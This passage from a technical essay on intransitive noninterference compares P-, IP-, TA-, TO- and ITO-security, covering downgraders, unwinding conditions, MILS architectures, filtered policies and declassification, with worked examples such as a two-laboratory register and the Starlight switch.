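The remedy resembles the case of the human officer who types "send 0" or "send 1", which P-security already allowed. In the state machines of the earlier definitions, every action is always possible, so the officer can type "send 1" when x is 0. If the machine ignored this mistake, L's view after "send 1" would depend on x, and the machine would no longer be P-secure. A CSP process can instead refuse the mistaken event, which then does not appear in the history. An automatic downgrader can therefore meet the condition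 without a human to supply the contents of what it releases.

This treatment assumes that the name of the action encodes the contents, which van der Meyden counts among "some very strong assumptions" behind it. A one-kilobyte file has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, and the model needs a separate event for each. This causes no problem in the theory, but it rules out any checking method that lists the events one by one.

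Sometimes the intermediary's events already name what they release. In an example from Mullins, a customer's account number goes in confidence to a clearing centre, which tells a merchant whether it has authorised the payment. The answer reveals something about the number, but this may be harmless. The centre's two possible answers are separate events, so under Roscoe and Goldsmith's condition the merchant can learn nothing about the account number beyond those answers. Mullins's own definition is closer to Haigh and Young's. It forbids high-level actions from affecting the low-level view only if no downgrading action has followed them, so a system that sent the merchant the whole account number along with the authorisation would still satisfy it.

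A system can satisfy Roscoe and Goldsmith's condition even if its log records an unacceptable leak. The file system that restores an old draft passes if D's event identifies the draft. An encryption device that sends plain text also passes, provided its events identify the plain text. In both cases, somebody who reads the log can see the leak and object to it.

### When the log is an output

A real downgrader may learn what it has released only from the result of its command. CSP can treat such results as "signal events", which users can see but cannot refuse. Roscoe and Goldsmith remarked that it was clear how to adapt their condition to signals but did not write down the definition. Van der Meyden reconstructed it and applied it to machines in which every action returns an output. In this second translation, each action becomes two events, the action itself followed by its output as a signal.

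The test works only if the outputs are signals, which Chaos cannot refuse. If Chaos could refuse them, it could perform an action of H and then refuse the result, stalling the whole system. L would detect this, and practically every machine would fail the test. With the outputs as signals, the process meets the adapted condition exactly when the machine is ITO-secure. ITO-security is weaker than P-security because it lets a domain pass on what it has observed, including the result of the transmitting action.

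The two translations give different answers because they treat D's observations differently. In the first, observing is optional, so the comparison includes histories in which D never looked at x, and L's view must not depend on what D would have seen. In the second, D's outputs are a compulsory part of the history and serve the same purpose as the log. A downgrader whose action d returns the value of x can therefore pass that value to L, even though the value does not appear in the name d. If d always returned 0 but still revealed the value of x to L, the machine would fail.

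This version is convenient for designers but gives the downgrader less control. Suppose the guard's "reject" command returns a copy of the rejected packet for the guard's records, and the bypass then delivers the packet to L. The guard's outputs determine what L sees, so the network meets the definition. Van der Meyden observes that this lets L know something merely because D has seen it. He thinks this could be an adequate notion of security if D's main job is to audit what flows from H to L, but not if D has to control it. A designer who wants control cannot simply adopt "Roscoe and Goldsmith's definition", since its meaning depends on how the designer models outputs.

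### Whose job it is to filter

Defenders of IP-security reply that Roscoe and Goldsmith expect the policy to control what is released, which is the downgrader's job. Von Oheimb objects that Roscoe and Goldsmith's examples are wrongly implemented downgraders, and that the problem comes at least partly from these assumed errors rather than from intransitivity. The defenders, like Rushby, hold that the arrows H ↝ D ↝ L only fix D's place in the system, and that a separate specification of D determines what it may release.

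*Component Security Integration*, by Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, applies this division of labour to the encryption controller. The overall policy is that no plain text may appear on the black network. If the controller is a single block of software, everything in it must be trustworthy, including the operating system, the network stacks, the utilities and the compiler's runtime. With a good architecture, far fewer parts need to be trustworthy, and each trusted component has a local policy. The crypto component must encrypt all its output. The header bypass must have low bandwidth and pass only data that looks like headers. Engineers gather evidence for each trusted component separately, then argue that the local policies and the architecture together are enough. Van der Meyden describes MILS (Multiple Independent Levels of Security and Safety), an approach to building high-assurance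 systems that follows the same plan.

This is a good answer to the two file-system examples. Any sensible specification of "release f" excludes releasing g or an old version of f, so whoever verifies the downgrader should find the bug, and the definition of IP-security does not also need to rule it out.

The reply works less well for the network. The guard's program may do exactly what its specification requires, because the fault lies in a connection beside it. The architecture is supposed to exclude such connections, but the network also satisfies IP-security, so a proof of the guard and a proof of the architecture can both succeed while the leak remains. Engineers could catch the leak by verifying everything that changes when the guard acts, including parts of the system outside the guard, but they separated the components to avoid much of that effort.

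Roscoe and Goldsmith's condition catches this bypass if the guard's events name only what it passes. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* keeps the permissive arrows and attaches functions that specify what the downgrader may release. Both methods require the designer to describe what is released. A definition that used only the arrows would have to consider what the guard knew when it acted, because a guard cannot have passed on a packet it never saw.

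## The third view: nobody may learn more than the intermediaries could know

Ron van der Meyden, of the University of New South Wales, found a different fault in IP-security. Roscoe and Goldsmith had objected to how much a single downgrader lets through. In van der Meyden's example, L learns something that no downgrader could have let through, because none of them knew it. He first published the argument in a 2007 conference paper, *What, indeed, is intransitive noninterference?*, and the journal version is van der Meyden (2015). The argument led him to three new definitions, all based on what the intermediaries could have known when they acted.

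### Two downgraders and a leaked order

The policy has two secret domains, H1 and H2, each with its own downgrader. The arrows are H1 ↝ D1 ↝ L and H2 ↝ D2 ↝ L. D1 may therefore know what H1 has done, but nothing about H2.

Suppose H1 and H2 are laboratories that write secret reports, and D1 and D2 are their release offices. Each office sees only its own laboratory's reports. When an office acts, everything its laboratory has written so far appears in a public register, which L reads. The register lists the released reports in the order the laboratories wrote them.

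This system is IP-secure, because L's list depends only on which reports a later release has covered and on the order in which the laboratories wrote them, and the intransitive purge preserves both. But L can tell from the list which laboratory wrote first. The two offices, D1 and D2, couldn't work that out even if they compared everything they had ever seen, because the domains share no clock.

Van der Meyden's own machine is more abstract. Its state is the whole sequence of actions so far, and each domain observes its own intransitive purge of that sequence. The machine is trivially IP-secure, since each domain observes exactly what the definition lets its observations depend on. After either h1 h2 d1 d2 or h2 h1 d1 d2, L observes the whole sequence, including the order of h1 and h2. In both runs, D1 observes the empty sequence, then h1, and then h1 d1 once it has acted. D2's observations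 are also the same in both runs. Eggert and colleagues give a smaller version in which L observes 1 for one order, 2 for the other and 0 in all other states, while every other domain always observes 0.

The fault is that the intransitive purge deletes some actions but leaves the rest in a single sequence, in their original order, and IP-security lets L learn anything about that sequence. The policy permits L to learn through D1 that h1 happened and through D2 that h2 happened, but it provides no route for L to learn that h1 came before h2.

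### What each domain could have been told

Van der Meyden's remedy is to model the passing of information explicitly. In this model, every action is also a message to all the domains that the acting domain may influence. The message contains the name of the action and everything the acting domain could have been told up to that moment. No domain can pass on more than this under the policy, so a domain may know at most what is in the messages it has received.

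The function ta (for "transmission of information about actions") computes this maximum. For a sequence α, an action a and an observer u:

- ta(ε, u) = ε.
- ta(αa, u) = ta(α, u), if dom(a) ↝ u does not hold.
- ta(αa, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) ↝ u.

The triple in the last line consists of what u already had, what the acting domain had just before it acted, and the action. The first two parts may be triples too, so the value is a tree. Because the definition takes actions off the end of the sequence, one can compute ta during the run.

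For the two-downgrader policy, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | In h1 h2 d1 d2 | In h2 h1 d1 d2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1, after both h-actions | (ε, ε, h1) | (ε, ε, h1) |
| D2, after both h-actions | (ε, ε, h2) | (ε, ε, h2) |
| L, after both h-actions | ε | ε |
| L, after d1 | (ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1) | (ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1) |
| L, after d2 | ((ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1), (ε, ε, h2), d2) | ((ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1), (ε, ε, h2), d2) |

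No matter when the actions happen, H2's adds nothing to D1's value and H1's adds nothing to D2's. So nothing the downgraders can send depends on the order in which H1 and H2 acted.

A machine is TA-secure for a policy if, for every domain u and all sequences α and β,

ta(α, u) = ta(β, u) implies obs(s₀·α, u) = obs(s₀·β, u).

L must therefore observe the same thing after both sequences, so the register fails. It would pass if it listed the reports in the order of their release. L is allowed to know whether D1 or D2 acted first, because both influence L directly, and exchanging d1 and d2 changes the value of ta for L.

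TA-security also gives the right answers for the earlier two-bit machines, in which h sets x to 1 and d copies x into y. The machine is secure when L observes y, because L sees 1 only if some d has followed some h, and the message sent by that d then includes h. It is not secure when L observes x directly, because ta has the same value for L, (ε, ε, l), after both l and h l, but L's observations differ.

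The order of actions can leak even with a single downgrader. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) describes a machine for H ↝ D ↝ L in which L observes 0 until D acts. After that, L observes 2 if the run began with L's own action l, and 1 if it did not. L can then distinguish h l d from l h d, and so learn whether H acted before or after L. The machine is IP-secure, because the purge for L keeps all three actions in place. But D never learns when L acts, so it could not have reported the order. In both runs ta gives L the same value, ((ε, ε, l), (ε, ε, h), d), yet L's observations differ, so the machine is not TA-secure. If the policy had an arrow from L to D, so that L could file requests, D could know the order and could pass it on.

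### Passing on what one has never observed

TA-security is defined by what a domain could have been told, regardless of what it has actually seen. If D always observes 0 in the two-bit machine, the action d still copies x into y, so L finds out from y whether H has acted even though D doesn't know. Van der Meyden compares D to somebody who forwards an email attachment without opening it.

This machine is TA-secure. After d alone, ta for L is (ε, ε, d), and after h d it is (ε, (ε, ε, h), d). The values differ, so L's observations are allowed to differ. That is a sensible result for a mail relay but a poor one for a downgrader whose job is to decide what to release. Van der Meyden agrees, and therefore proposed a stricter definition in which a domain can transmit only what it has observed.

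This requires a record of a domain's experience. The view of u after α, written view(α, u), is the sequence of u's own actions and observations during the run. An observation that merely repeats the one before it, with no action of u's in between, is left out, because without a clock u can't tell how long an unchanged observation has lasted. The function to (for "transmission of information about observations") uses views in place of the acting domain's theoretical maximum:

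- to(ε, u) = obs(s₀, u).
- to(αa, u) = to(α, u), if dom(a) ↝ u does not hold.
- to(αa, u) = (to(α, u), view(α, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) ↝ u.

A machine is TO-secure if to(α, u) = to(β, u) always implies obs(s₀·α, u) = obs(s₀·β, u). If D always observes 0, its view just before d is 0 whether or not H has acted. The value of to for L is then (0, 0, d) after both d and h d, but L observes 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so the machine is not TO-secure.

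The same condition can also be stated without trees. According to Eggert and colleagues, a machine is TO-secure exactly when u's observation depends only on the original purge of the sequence and the views of the other domains that may influence u directly, each taken up to that domain's last action. Whatever a downgrader has seen since its last action doesn't count, because the downgrader has had no chance to send it.

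ITO-security adjusts the timing. Suppose that D observes y instead of x. It then finds out whether H has acted only by performing d, and the same action releases the answer to L. TO-security rejects this, since D's view just before d is still 0 in both runs. ITO-security (the I stands for "immediate") lets an action transmit what the acting domain observes as a result of it:

- ito(ε, u) = obs(s₀, u).
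- ito(αa, u) = ito(α, u), if dom(a) ↝ u does not hold.
- ito(αa, u) = (ito(α, u), view(α, u), a), if dom(a) = u.
- ito(αa, u) = (ito(α, u), view(αa, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) ↝ u and dom(a) is not u.

The condition on observations is the same as before, with ito in place of to. D's view after d alone is "0 d 0", and after h d it is "0 d 1", so L may observe the difference. The line for u's own actions uses the older view because the definition has to constrain u's new observation. If the record already contained that observation, the condition would hold automatically. Roscoe and Goldsmith's test yields the same definition when outputs are signals.

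TA-security, like IP-security, fails to rule out any of the three faults in the file systems and the network with a hidden bypass. With a single downgrader D, ta for D contains everything that H has ever done, and D's next action sends all of it to L.

TO-security detects the release of information that the downgrader D could not have known, but not the release of information that D knew and would have refused to pass on. If releasing file f also releases g, the system fails when D can see only f, but it can pass when g has been on D's screen. The old draft of a file can also get through if D ever saw it, because D's view includes everything D has observed. A bypass fails if it delivers packets that the guard never saw, but TO-security allows it to deliver a packet that the guard read and rejected, because that packet is part of the guard's view.

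### From strictest to most lenient

All five definitions have the same form. Two sequences that leave the same record for u must give u the same observation, and the definitions differ in what goes into the record. Van der Meyden established that P-security implies TO-security, which implies ITO-security, which implies TA-security, which implies IP-security:

P ⇒ TO ⇒ ITO ⇒ TA ⇒ IP.

A definition is stricter when its record contains less, because more pairs of sequences then share the same record. The value of to for u lists every action that the purge would keep and adds views, so P-security is stricter than TO-security. TO-security is in turn stricter than ITO-security, because a view after an action contains the view before it. Two sequences with the same intransitive purge always have the same ta, so the definition based on ta is stricter than the one based on the intransitive purge,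 which is the least strict of these definitions.

The step from ITO to TA is less direct. Views depend on the machine, while ta depends only on the policy, so the argument has to use the fact that the machine is ITO-secure. In such a machine, no domain can observe more than the messages to it allow, so by induction its view contains no more information than its ta. Messages made of views therefore carry no more information than messages made of ta.

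None of the implications can be reversed. The machines discussed so far separate all five definitions. In the first four rows the policy is H ↝ D ↝ L.

| Machine | P | TO | ITO | TA | IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D sees x and types "send 0" or "send 1" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| d copies x into y, D always sees x | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| d copies x into y, D sees only y | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
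| d copies x into y, D sees neither | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Two downgraders, register in order of writing | no | no | no | no | yes |

For transitive policies, all five definitions are equivalent, because P-security and IP-security are then the same condition and the other three definitions lie between them in the chain. The argument over the right definition therefore concerns only policies that require an intermediary, and results about ordinary multilevel security don't depend on which definition is chosen.

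### Only the order

Eggert and colleagues showed in 2011 that TA-security is exactly IP-security plus the requirement that u must not learn the order of certain neighbouring actions, which they call swappable.

When action a comes immediately before action b in a run, any domain that both dom(a) and dom(b) may influence directly is a possible witness to their order. For an observer u, the two actions are swappable if u is not a possible witness and no possible witness performs a, b or any later action in the run. In that case, no domain that could know the order has had an opportunity to pass it on.

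H1 may influence itself and D1, and H2 may influence itself and D2. These sets do not overlap, so h1 and h2 are always swappable for L. The actions d1 and d2 are not, because L is a witness. If the two laboratories also share a clerk, C, with the arrows H1 ↝ C, H2 ↝ C and C ↝ L, then L may learn which report came first if C acts after both, but not if C never acts.

The theorem is that two sequences have the same ta for u exactly when swaps of this kind can turn the intransitive purge of one into that of the other. So to test an IP-secure machine for TA-security, it is enough to start in each reachable state, perform two swappable actions in both orders, continue with the same actions after each order, and compare what u observes. This condition is much easier to work with than one about trees, and algorithms for checking TA-security rely on it.

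It also shows that TA-security changes IP-security only by ruling out one kind of leak that IP-security allows, which is why the faulty file systems still pass.

### Rushby's conditions already prove the stronger property

Rushby proposed three unwinding conditions for proving IP-security under intransitive policies. Van der Meyden showed that any machine that meets them is also TA-secure, so people who used this method had proved more than they claimed.

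The reason is that in both weak step consistency and ta, what u has after an action a depends only on a and on what u and dom(a) had before it. We can therefore prove by induction that if α and β have the same ta for u, they lead to states that look the same to u. If the last action of either sequence may not influence u, we can drop it, because it changes neither ta for u nor, by local respect, how the state looks to u. Otherwise both sequences must end in the same action a, and before a they had the same ta for u and for dom(a). By the induction hypothesis, the states before a looked the same to both domains, so by weak step consistency the states after a look the same to u. Output consistency then gives the equal observations that TA-security requires.

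In the register example, local respect and weak step consistency force the states after h1 h2 and h2 h1 to look the same to D1, D2 and L. The two states must then still look the same to L after d1 d2, but L reads different lists. No choice of relations works, so Rushby's method cannot certify this system, even though the system satisfies the definition that the method was supposed to prove.

The conditions are also complete for TA-security when applied to a machine's "unfolding", which behaves identically but whose state records the entire sequence of actions so far. Van der Meyden proved that a machine is TA-secure exactly when relations satisfying the conditions exist on its unfolding. There, two sequences can be defined to look the same to u when they have the same ta for u. Local respect and weak step consistency then follow from the definition of ta, and output consistency is TA-security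 itself.

On the original states, suitable relations may not exist, because several histories can lead to the same state. One example has the policy H ↝ D ↝ L and two bits, x and y, both initially 0. The actions h and l each set x to 1, and d copies x into y. L observes y, and H and D observe nothing. This machine is TA-secure, because L knows about its own actions and D may tell it about H's. But h takes the initial state to the state with x = 1, so by local respect those two states must look the same to L. The action l leads to the same state, so they must also look the same to D. Weak step consistency then requires them to look the same to L after d, but L observes 0 in one and 1 in the other.

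The conditions fail because the state does not record which component set x. Suppose the state instead has one bit for H, another for L, and a y that is 1 if either bit was 1 when D last acted. The machine then behaves as before, and the conditions hold. D's view needs only H's bit, and L's view needs only its own bit and y. An engineer whose proof fails on a machine that seems secure may therefore only need to add some history to the state. In 2013 Eggert and colleagues found other unwinding conditions, for both IP-security and TA-security, that are complete on the machine's own states.

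A proof of IP-security, the older definition, also proves TA-security if it used Rushby's conditions. A proof that worked directly from the definition of ipurge, or used an algorithm that tests only IP-security, does not establish TA-security without a separate check of the order of swappable actions.

This also seems to be the best argument for replacing the older definition, IP-security. The machines that TA-security excludes are exactly those that the standard method could never have certified, however much history one added to their states, so anyone who relies on that method can switch to the stricter definition without losing any proofs. This holds even if one thinks that the policy is only meant to put D1 and D2 in the way, and that leaking the order of two events which both offices have released matters little.

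Van der Meyden also relates access tables to TA-security, after relaxing Rushby's assumption about new values so that a location's new value may also depend on its old one. Every system that meets the relaxed assumptions, with a table that agrees with the policy, is TA-secure. Conversely, the unfolding of every TA-secure machine can be described as such a system. If each domain also observes everything it has permission to read, the system is TO-secure. The machine in which d copies a bit that D never sees doesn't meet this last condition, since D must have permission to read x in order to copy it, but x never appears among its observations. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang (2012), in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, value this theory because the definition, the proof method and the engineering discipline support one another.

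### Pooling what the intermediaries know

The case against IP-security rests on the intuition that whatever L knows about other domains must have come from D1 and D2, so the two together should be able to work it out. Logicians call what a group can work out by combining its members' views distributed knowledge. A domain knows a fact if the fact is true of every sequence that would have given the domain the same view. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true of every sequence that would have left each member's view unchanged. In the two-downgrader machine, L knows that h1 came before h2, but D1 and D2 do not have distributed knowledge of this, because each would have the same view if the order were reversed.

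Van der Meyden himself raised an objection to this standard test in 2008. Suppose two low domains, L1 and L2, may both influence H, and H observes all actions in order. The policy is transitive and the system is plainly secure. H knows whether L1's action l1 came before L2's action l2, but L1 and L2 each see only their own actions, so they could not work out the order even by combining what they know. The test therefore treats H's knowledge of the order as having no permitted source, although H got it by watching both of them act.

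The test was too strict, so he weakened it. When the group pools its views, it now also gets the order in which its members acted. H passes this weaker test, but IP-security still fails it. In the two runs with two downgraders, D1 and D2 act in the same order, d1 d2, so knowing the order does not tell them whether h1 or h2 came first.

He had to refine the intuition further to make it match the definitions. The pool should contain only what each member had when it last acted, because anything it learned later has not reached anyone else. For TO-security, the pool should contain the members' views, and for TA-security, what they could have been told, whether or not they observed it. With these changes, security implies that whatever u knows about the others is in the pool of those who may influence u directly.

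The converse still fails, and the machine in which L discovers whether it acted before H is a counterexample. L learns how the actions of H and D fall between its own, which a test restricted to facts about other domains misses. Once the test covers such facts and the pool includes the points at which u acted, a machine is TA-secure if and only if every domain's knowledge passes the test based on what its informants could have been told. It is TO-secure if and only if every domain's knowledge passes the test based on what its informants observed.

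This gives the definitions a meaning that doesn't depend on trees or purges, and supports them better than a single counterexample does. But it holds only for policies without cycles. If L may influence D, L can combine what it knows it did to D with what comes back, and may deduce things that D alone could not. Even an ordinary downgrader that accepts requests from low users creates such a cycle. Van der Meyden left the case of policies with cycles open.

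### Later doubts

The new definitions have drawn less outside criticism than the one they correct, and van der Meyden identified their main limits himself, alone or with co-authors. One of his tests concerned refinement. Designers often begin with a coarse architecture and later split a component into parts, with arrows between the parts. A definition would have a serious flaw if a system could satisfy it for the detailed design but violate it for the coarse one. Van der Meyden (2012) found that all five definitions pass this test, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

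A more serious limit is that all of this theory assumes deterministic machines. Engelhardt and colleagues argue that when an action can have several outcomes, comparing what u observes at the end of a run is no longer enough, and one must also consider domains that collude outside the system. Policies that change during a run also need new definitions. Earlier proposals for them were based on the intransitive purge and, as *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* points out, get the two-downgrader example wrong just as IP-security does.

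TO-security is the closest of the three to what one wants from a guard, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary finite machine satisfies it. Eggert and colleagues conclude that no simple set of unwinding conditions can be complete for it either. Even when a guard satisfies TO-security, a single action may release everything the guard has observed.

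## How to limit what the intermediary may pass on

Even TO-security lets a guard release everything it has seen, so the policy designer needs a separate description of what the guard may release. One approach is to put this description in a specification of the guard and check the guard's own program against it. Another is to write the same description into the policy and check everything that the receiving domain can observe against it.

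### Proving the architecture and the parts separately

MILS, a US Air Force initiative, follows the first approach and divides a design into two levels. At the policy level, designers draw the components and the permitted arrows, choose which components to trust, and give each trusted component a local rule. At the resource-sharing level, they enforce the arrows even though the components may share processors, file systems and network links. They can do this with separate hardware, separation kernels, encryption, or periods processing, in which a machine handles one security level at a time and operators clear it between levels. The backers of MILS hope suppliers will sell these mechanisms and trusted components ready-made, so that designers can reuse the evidence for them in each new system.

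In the encryption controller, the architecture and the local rules for Crypto and the Bypass together ensure that whatever Red causes to appear on the network is either ciphertext or a short, well-formed header, even if Red's software is hostile.

Red can still leak data without breaking the rules. If the Bypass accepts 1,024 different headers, hostile software in Red can send ten bits of user data with every message by choosing among them. Limiting the Bypass's bandwidth would help, but a model without a clock can express only limits on the number and size of headers per message. Red could also signal by varying the time between messages, and van der Meyden lists timing attacks among the things his definitions don't cover.

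Roscoe and Goldsmith's hidden bypass exposed a gap between proving a component and proving the architecture. Closing it requires evidence about the connections as well as the components. Trustworthy Systems' *Security Architecture* describes a project in which the architecture model corresponds to trusted component code, verified "glue" code and verified system initialisation. Verifying initialisation matters because even a correct model doesn't describe the running system if the startup code connects the components differently.

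### Putting the rule on the arrow

In *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security*, Stephen Chong and van der Meyden close the gap differently, with extended architectures in which an arrow may carry a filter function f. When a domain performs action a after the sequence α, the action may transmit only f(α, a) along that arrow. This value can be anything, such as a header or a vote count, and ε means that nothing may pass. An arrow without a filter works as in TA-security, so it transmits everything the acting domain could have been told.

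The record for an observer u, written fta(α, u), starts empty and grows as follows:

- If dom(a) has no arrow to u, then fta(αa, u) = fta(α, u).
- If the arrow has no filter, then fta(αa, u) is fta(α, u) with the pair (fta(α, dom(a)), a) added at the end.
- If the arrow has a filter f, then fta(αa, u) is fta(α, u) with f(α, a) added at the end, or unchanged if f(α, a) = ε.

A machine is FTA-compliant if fta(α, u) = fta(β, u) always implies obs(s₀·α, u) = obs(s₀·β, u). (FTA stands for "filtered transmission of information about actions".) If no arrow has a filter, FTA-compliance is the same as TA-security.

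Each filter may depend only on information that the policy allows its own domain to have. In the encryption controller, for example, a designer might want the Bypass to send a header only after Crypto has sent the matching body. The policy doesn't allow information about what Crypto has sent to reach the Bypass, so the designer can't use this filter without first adding an arrow from Crypto to the Bypass.

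A filter that returns ε for malformed headers does what the designer wants. If the Bypass sends one anyway, Black's observation changes while its record stays the same, so the machine is not compliant. This is true whether the fault is in the Bypass's program or in a connection beside it. The hidden connection beside the guard also makes the machine noncompliant, because L's observations must not change after a rejection.

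Encryption suits this method less well, because Chong and van der Meyden want guarantees that hold no matter how much computing power an attacker has. Suppose Crypto uses a fixed key and its filter returns the ciphertext. Different plaintexts then have different ciphertexts, since otherwise nobody could decrypt them. Black's record therefore determines the plaintext, and a machine that showed Black the plaintext as soon as Crypto sent the ciphertext would be compliant. The filter helps only if the choice of key is one of Crypto's actions and there are enough keys for one ciphertext to fit many plaintexts. With an ordinary cipher, engineers still need a separate proof that what leaves the device is the ciphertext, and a cryptographic argument that it hides the message.

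### A switch between two networks

Filters work better when the intermediary discards information instead of scrambling it. One of Chong and van der Meyden's case studies is the Starlight Interactive Link, a device that lets a user on a high-security network also work on a low-security one. The user's keyboard and mouse connect to the device, and a switch determines which network receives their input. Data may go from the low network to the high one but not back.

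The domains are the high network H, the low network L and the device S. L may influence H, H and S may influence each other, and S may influence L through a filter. Without the filter, as soon as the user pressed a key, TA-security would allow L to learn everything H had done, since H ↝ S ↝ L.

The switch starts on High, and the action t moves it to the other network. The filter passes every t, and it passes S's other actions only if the number of earlier t's is odd, which means that the switch is on Low. Suppose the user types k₁, switches, types k₂, switches back and types k₃:

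| Action of S | Switch before the action | Passes to L |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | High | nothing |
| t | High | t |
| k₂ | Low | k₂ |
| t | Low | t |
| k₃ | High | nothing |

The system-wide property is that L never knows anything that depends on H's actions or on what the user typed to High. To prove it, take any sequence α and delete all of H's actions, along with every action of S except t that happens while the switch is on High. Call the result low(α). By induction on the length of α, both sequences give L the same record:

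- An action of H adds nothing to L's record, because H has no arrow to L.
- Input to High adds nothing, because the filter returns ε.
- Input to Low, or a t, adds the same value in both sequences, since low(α) keeps every t and the switch is therefore in the same position.
- An action of L adds the action and L's earlier record, which are the same in both sequences by the induction hypothesis.

Two runs that differ only in the deleted actions therefore give L the same record and, in a compliant machine, the same observations throughout. If a statement is true in one of these runs and false in the other, L can't determine whether it is true. The proof uses only the diagram and the filter, so it holds for every compliant machine, regardless of the software on either network.

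To show that a real machine is compliant, engineers can extend Rushby's check of an access table. Arrows with filters count like any others in that check, but they add two conditions on the locations that a trusted domain can alter and the receiver can read:

- If the filter returns ε for an action, the action must leave these locations unchanged.
- If filters return the same value for two actions, and a location has the same value before each, it must also have the same value afterwards.

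A key pressed while the switch is on High must therefore change no location that L can read. When the switch is on Low, the new contents of such a location may depend only on the key and the old contents. Engineers can check both conditions one state at a time, using one bit that records the position of the switch, and only S needs this extra verification.

A policy can also state a requirement on a filter without choosing the filter. In Chong and van der Meyden's model of an election, the results must stay the same if any voters exchange their ballots, so the filter may release a tally for each candidate but not a list of names with votes. If Alice thinks that Bob may have voted for one candidate and Charlie for another, she must also consider the reverse possible. This gives anonymity but does not always keep votes secret. A unanimous result reveals every vote, and in an election with two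 voters, each may be able to work out the other's vote.

### Where, what and who

The intermediary may also be a few lines inside a larger program. Programming-language researchers call the deliberate release of secret data declassification. They classify the methods for controlling it by what a program releases, who can cause the release, where it happens and when. Requiring data to pass through a downgrader mainly controls where it is released, and adding a filter also controls what is released.

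In *Controlled Declassification based on Intransitive Noninterference* (2004), Mantel and Sands applied the idea of a compulsory intermediary to program code. They saw the main difficulty as allowing exceptions to a security policy without allowing too much. Their security condition controls where in a program downgrading can occur, and is based on bisimulation, which compares runs step by step and not only by their final results. They also provide a sound type system, a set of rules for checking a program's text that accepts only programs that meet the condition.

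A rule that controls only where a release happens can let out more information than intended. Suppose a shop may log the last four digits of a sixteen-digit card number, and its program has one marked statement that copies the last four digits of a variable c to the log. If a faulty or malicious line first removes the last four digits from c, the marked statement logs the next four, and after four rounds the log contains the whole number. This doesn't violate the rule, because every release happened at the marked statement. A rule that limits what is released catches the fault, because two cards with the same last four digits produce different logs.

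The opposite fault occurs when an error message includes the four permitted digits. A rule about what may be released allows this because the message reveals only permitted digits, but a rule about where they may be released forbids it because the statement that produces the message isn't marked for release. Even both rules together are not enough if the shop allows any four digits per purchase and lets the customer choose them. Each release then contains only four digits and happens at the marked statement, but an attacker can collect all sixteen by choosing different digits in each of four purchases, so the shop also has to control who chooses the digits.

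Controls on what is released, where, and by whom are complementary. *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security* (Mantel and Reinhard, 2007) proposed conditions for what and where. Lux and Mantel then combined control of where with a condition on who can initiate a release, and observed that no existing approach adequately controlled all the dimensions.

Architectural policies can also control more precisely where information is released. In *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference*, Zhang (2010) attaches the policy to groups of actions instead of whole domains, so a designer can specify that only the downgrader's release actions permit information to flow from H to L. Under IP-security, any action of the downgrader permits this, even reading its mail. Zhang suggests that the finer control may partly answer Roscoe and Goldsmith's criticism. The answer is only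 partial because a single release action still permits L to learn about everything H did before it.

### Splitting a box in the diagram

All five definitions, from P-security to IP-security, keep their guarantee when designers split a component into parts, but van der Meyden's proof requires two conditions. Every component in the coarse diagram must contain at least one part, and an arrow from a part of one component to a part of another requires an arrow from the first component to the second. Arrows between parts of the same component are unrestricted. To compare the system with the coarse diagram, one treats all the parts of a component as one domain and combines their actions and observations.

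In his example, the high side of a downgrader policy is split into two users and a database, and the low side into two users. Information from the high users can reach the low users only through the database and then the downgrader. A system that satisfies this detailed policy also satisfies the original policy, H ↝ D ↝ L.

The theorem holds for P-security because the purge for a small box deletes everything that the purge for its large box deletes, and perhaps more. Two sequences that agree after the coarse purge also agree after the fine one, so each small box observes the same thing in both. The proof for ITO-security takes more care, because two runs can have the same coarse record but different fine ones. This cannot happen in a machine that is ITO-secure for the detailed policy, and the theorem covers only such machines.

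Designers can therefore prove a property on a simple diagram and apply it to a detailed one. Chong and van der Meyden do this for the Hinke-Schaefer database design, which has separate database programs for high and low data and lets the high program read the low program's files. The detailed diagram has six boxes: a user, a database program and a set of files at each level. It refines the two-box policy L ↝ H, so the observations of the three low boxes reveal nothing that depends on the high boxes' actions, even when combined in order.

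Reducing what a domain can observe preserves P-, TA- and IP-security, but van der Meyden found that it may break TO- and ITO-security, because these also require the sender to have seen what the receiver learns. For example, if D's screen goes blank but D's action still copies H's bit to L, then L learns something that D no longer knows. An engineer who simplifies a guard's display may therefore invalidate a proof of TO- or ITO-security, unless the guard can still work out everything it used to see from what it sees now.

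When a design uses filters, a more detailed version must also respect the coarse version's limits. It does so if, whenever two runs give a large box the same record, they also give each small box inside it the same record. Chong and van der Meyden apply this to an agency with covert employees, C, and other staff, P, who use a common store, H. A downgrader, D, releases material from the store to the public, L. The filter on D ↝ L passes only what D could have known if C had been cut off from everyone else, so L learns nothing about C. But if the store mixes data about C and P, it isn't clear how D could obey this rule on its own.

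One remedy is for the store to keep a secure record of where each item came from. The other is to change the diagram by splitting the store into H_C and H_P, and P into a trusted group, T, and an untrusted group, U. D receives high-security data only from H_P. T's arrow to H_P has a filter that passes T's own actions but nothing T has learned from others. The arrow from D to L then needs no filter, and the theorem that L learns nothing about C carries over from the coarse diagram. D can release everything it has without revealing anything about C, so this rule now depends on trusting T rather than D.

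### Intermediaries that others can feed or persuade

A correct filter may still depend on data that an adversary controls. Suppose a downgrader may release any document marked "public", and a hostile program on the high side puts that mark on a secret file. The filter lets the file through, and the machine still complies with the policy. The same would happen if the agency's store let anybody change the record of where an item came from. Boebert and Kain's labeller had the same problem. The policy therefore has to protect the labels as well as the documents.

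An adversary on the low side can use a series of requests to extract information. A filter can limit the total extracted because it can depend on the whole history. For the card number, it could return ε for any further digits once the downgrader has released four different ones. This limit holds whatever the attacker requests, and the downgrader can enforce it because it can keep track of what it has already released.

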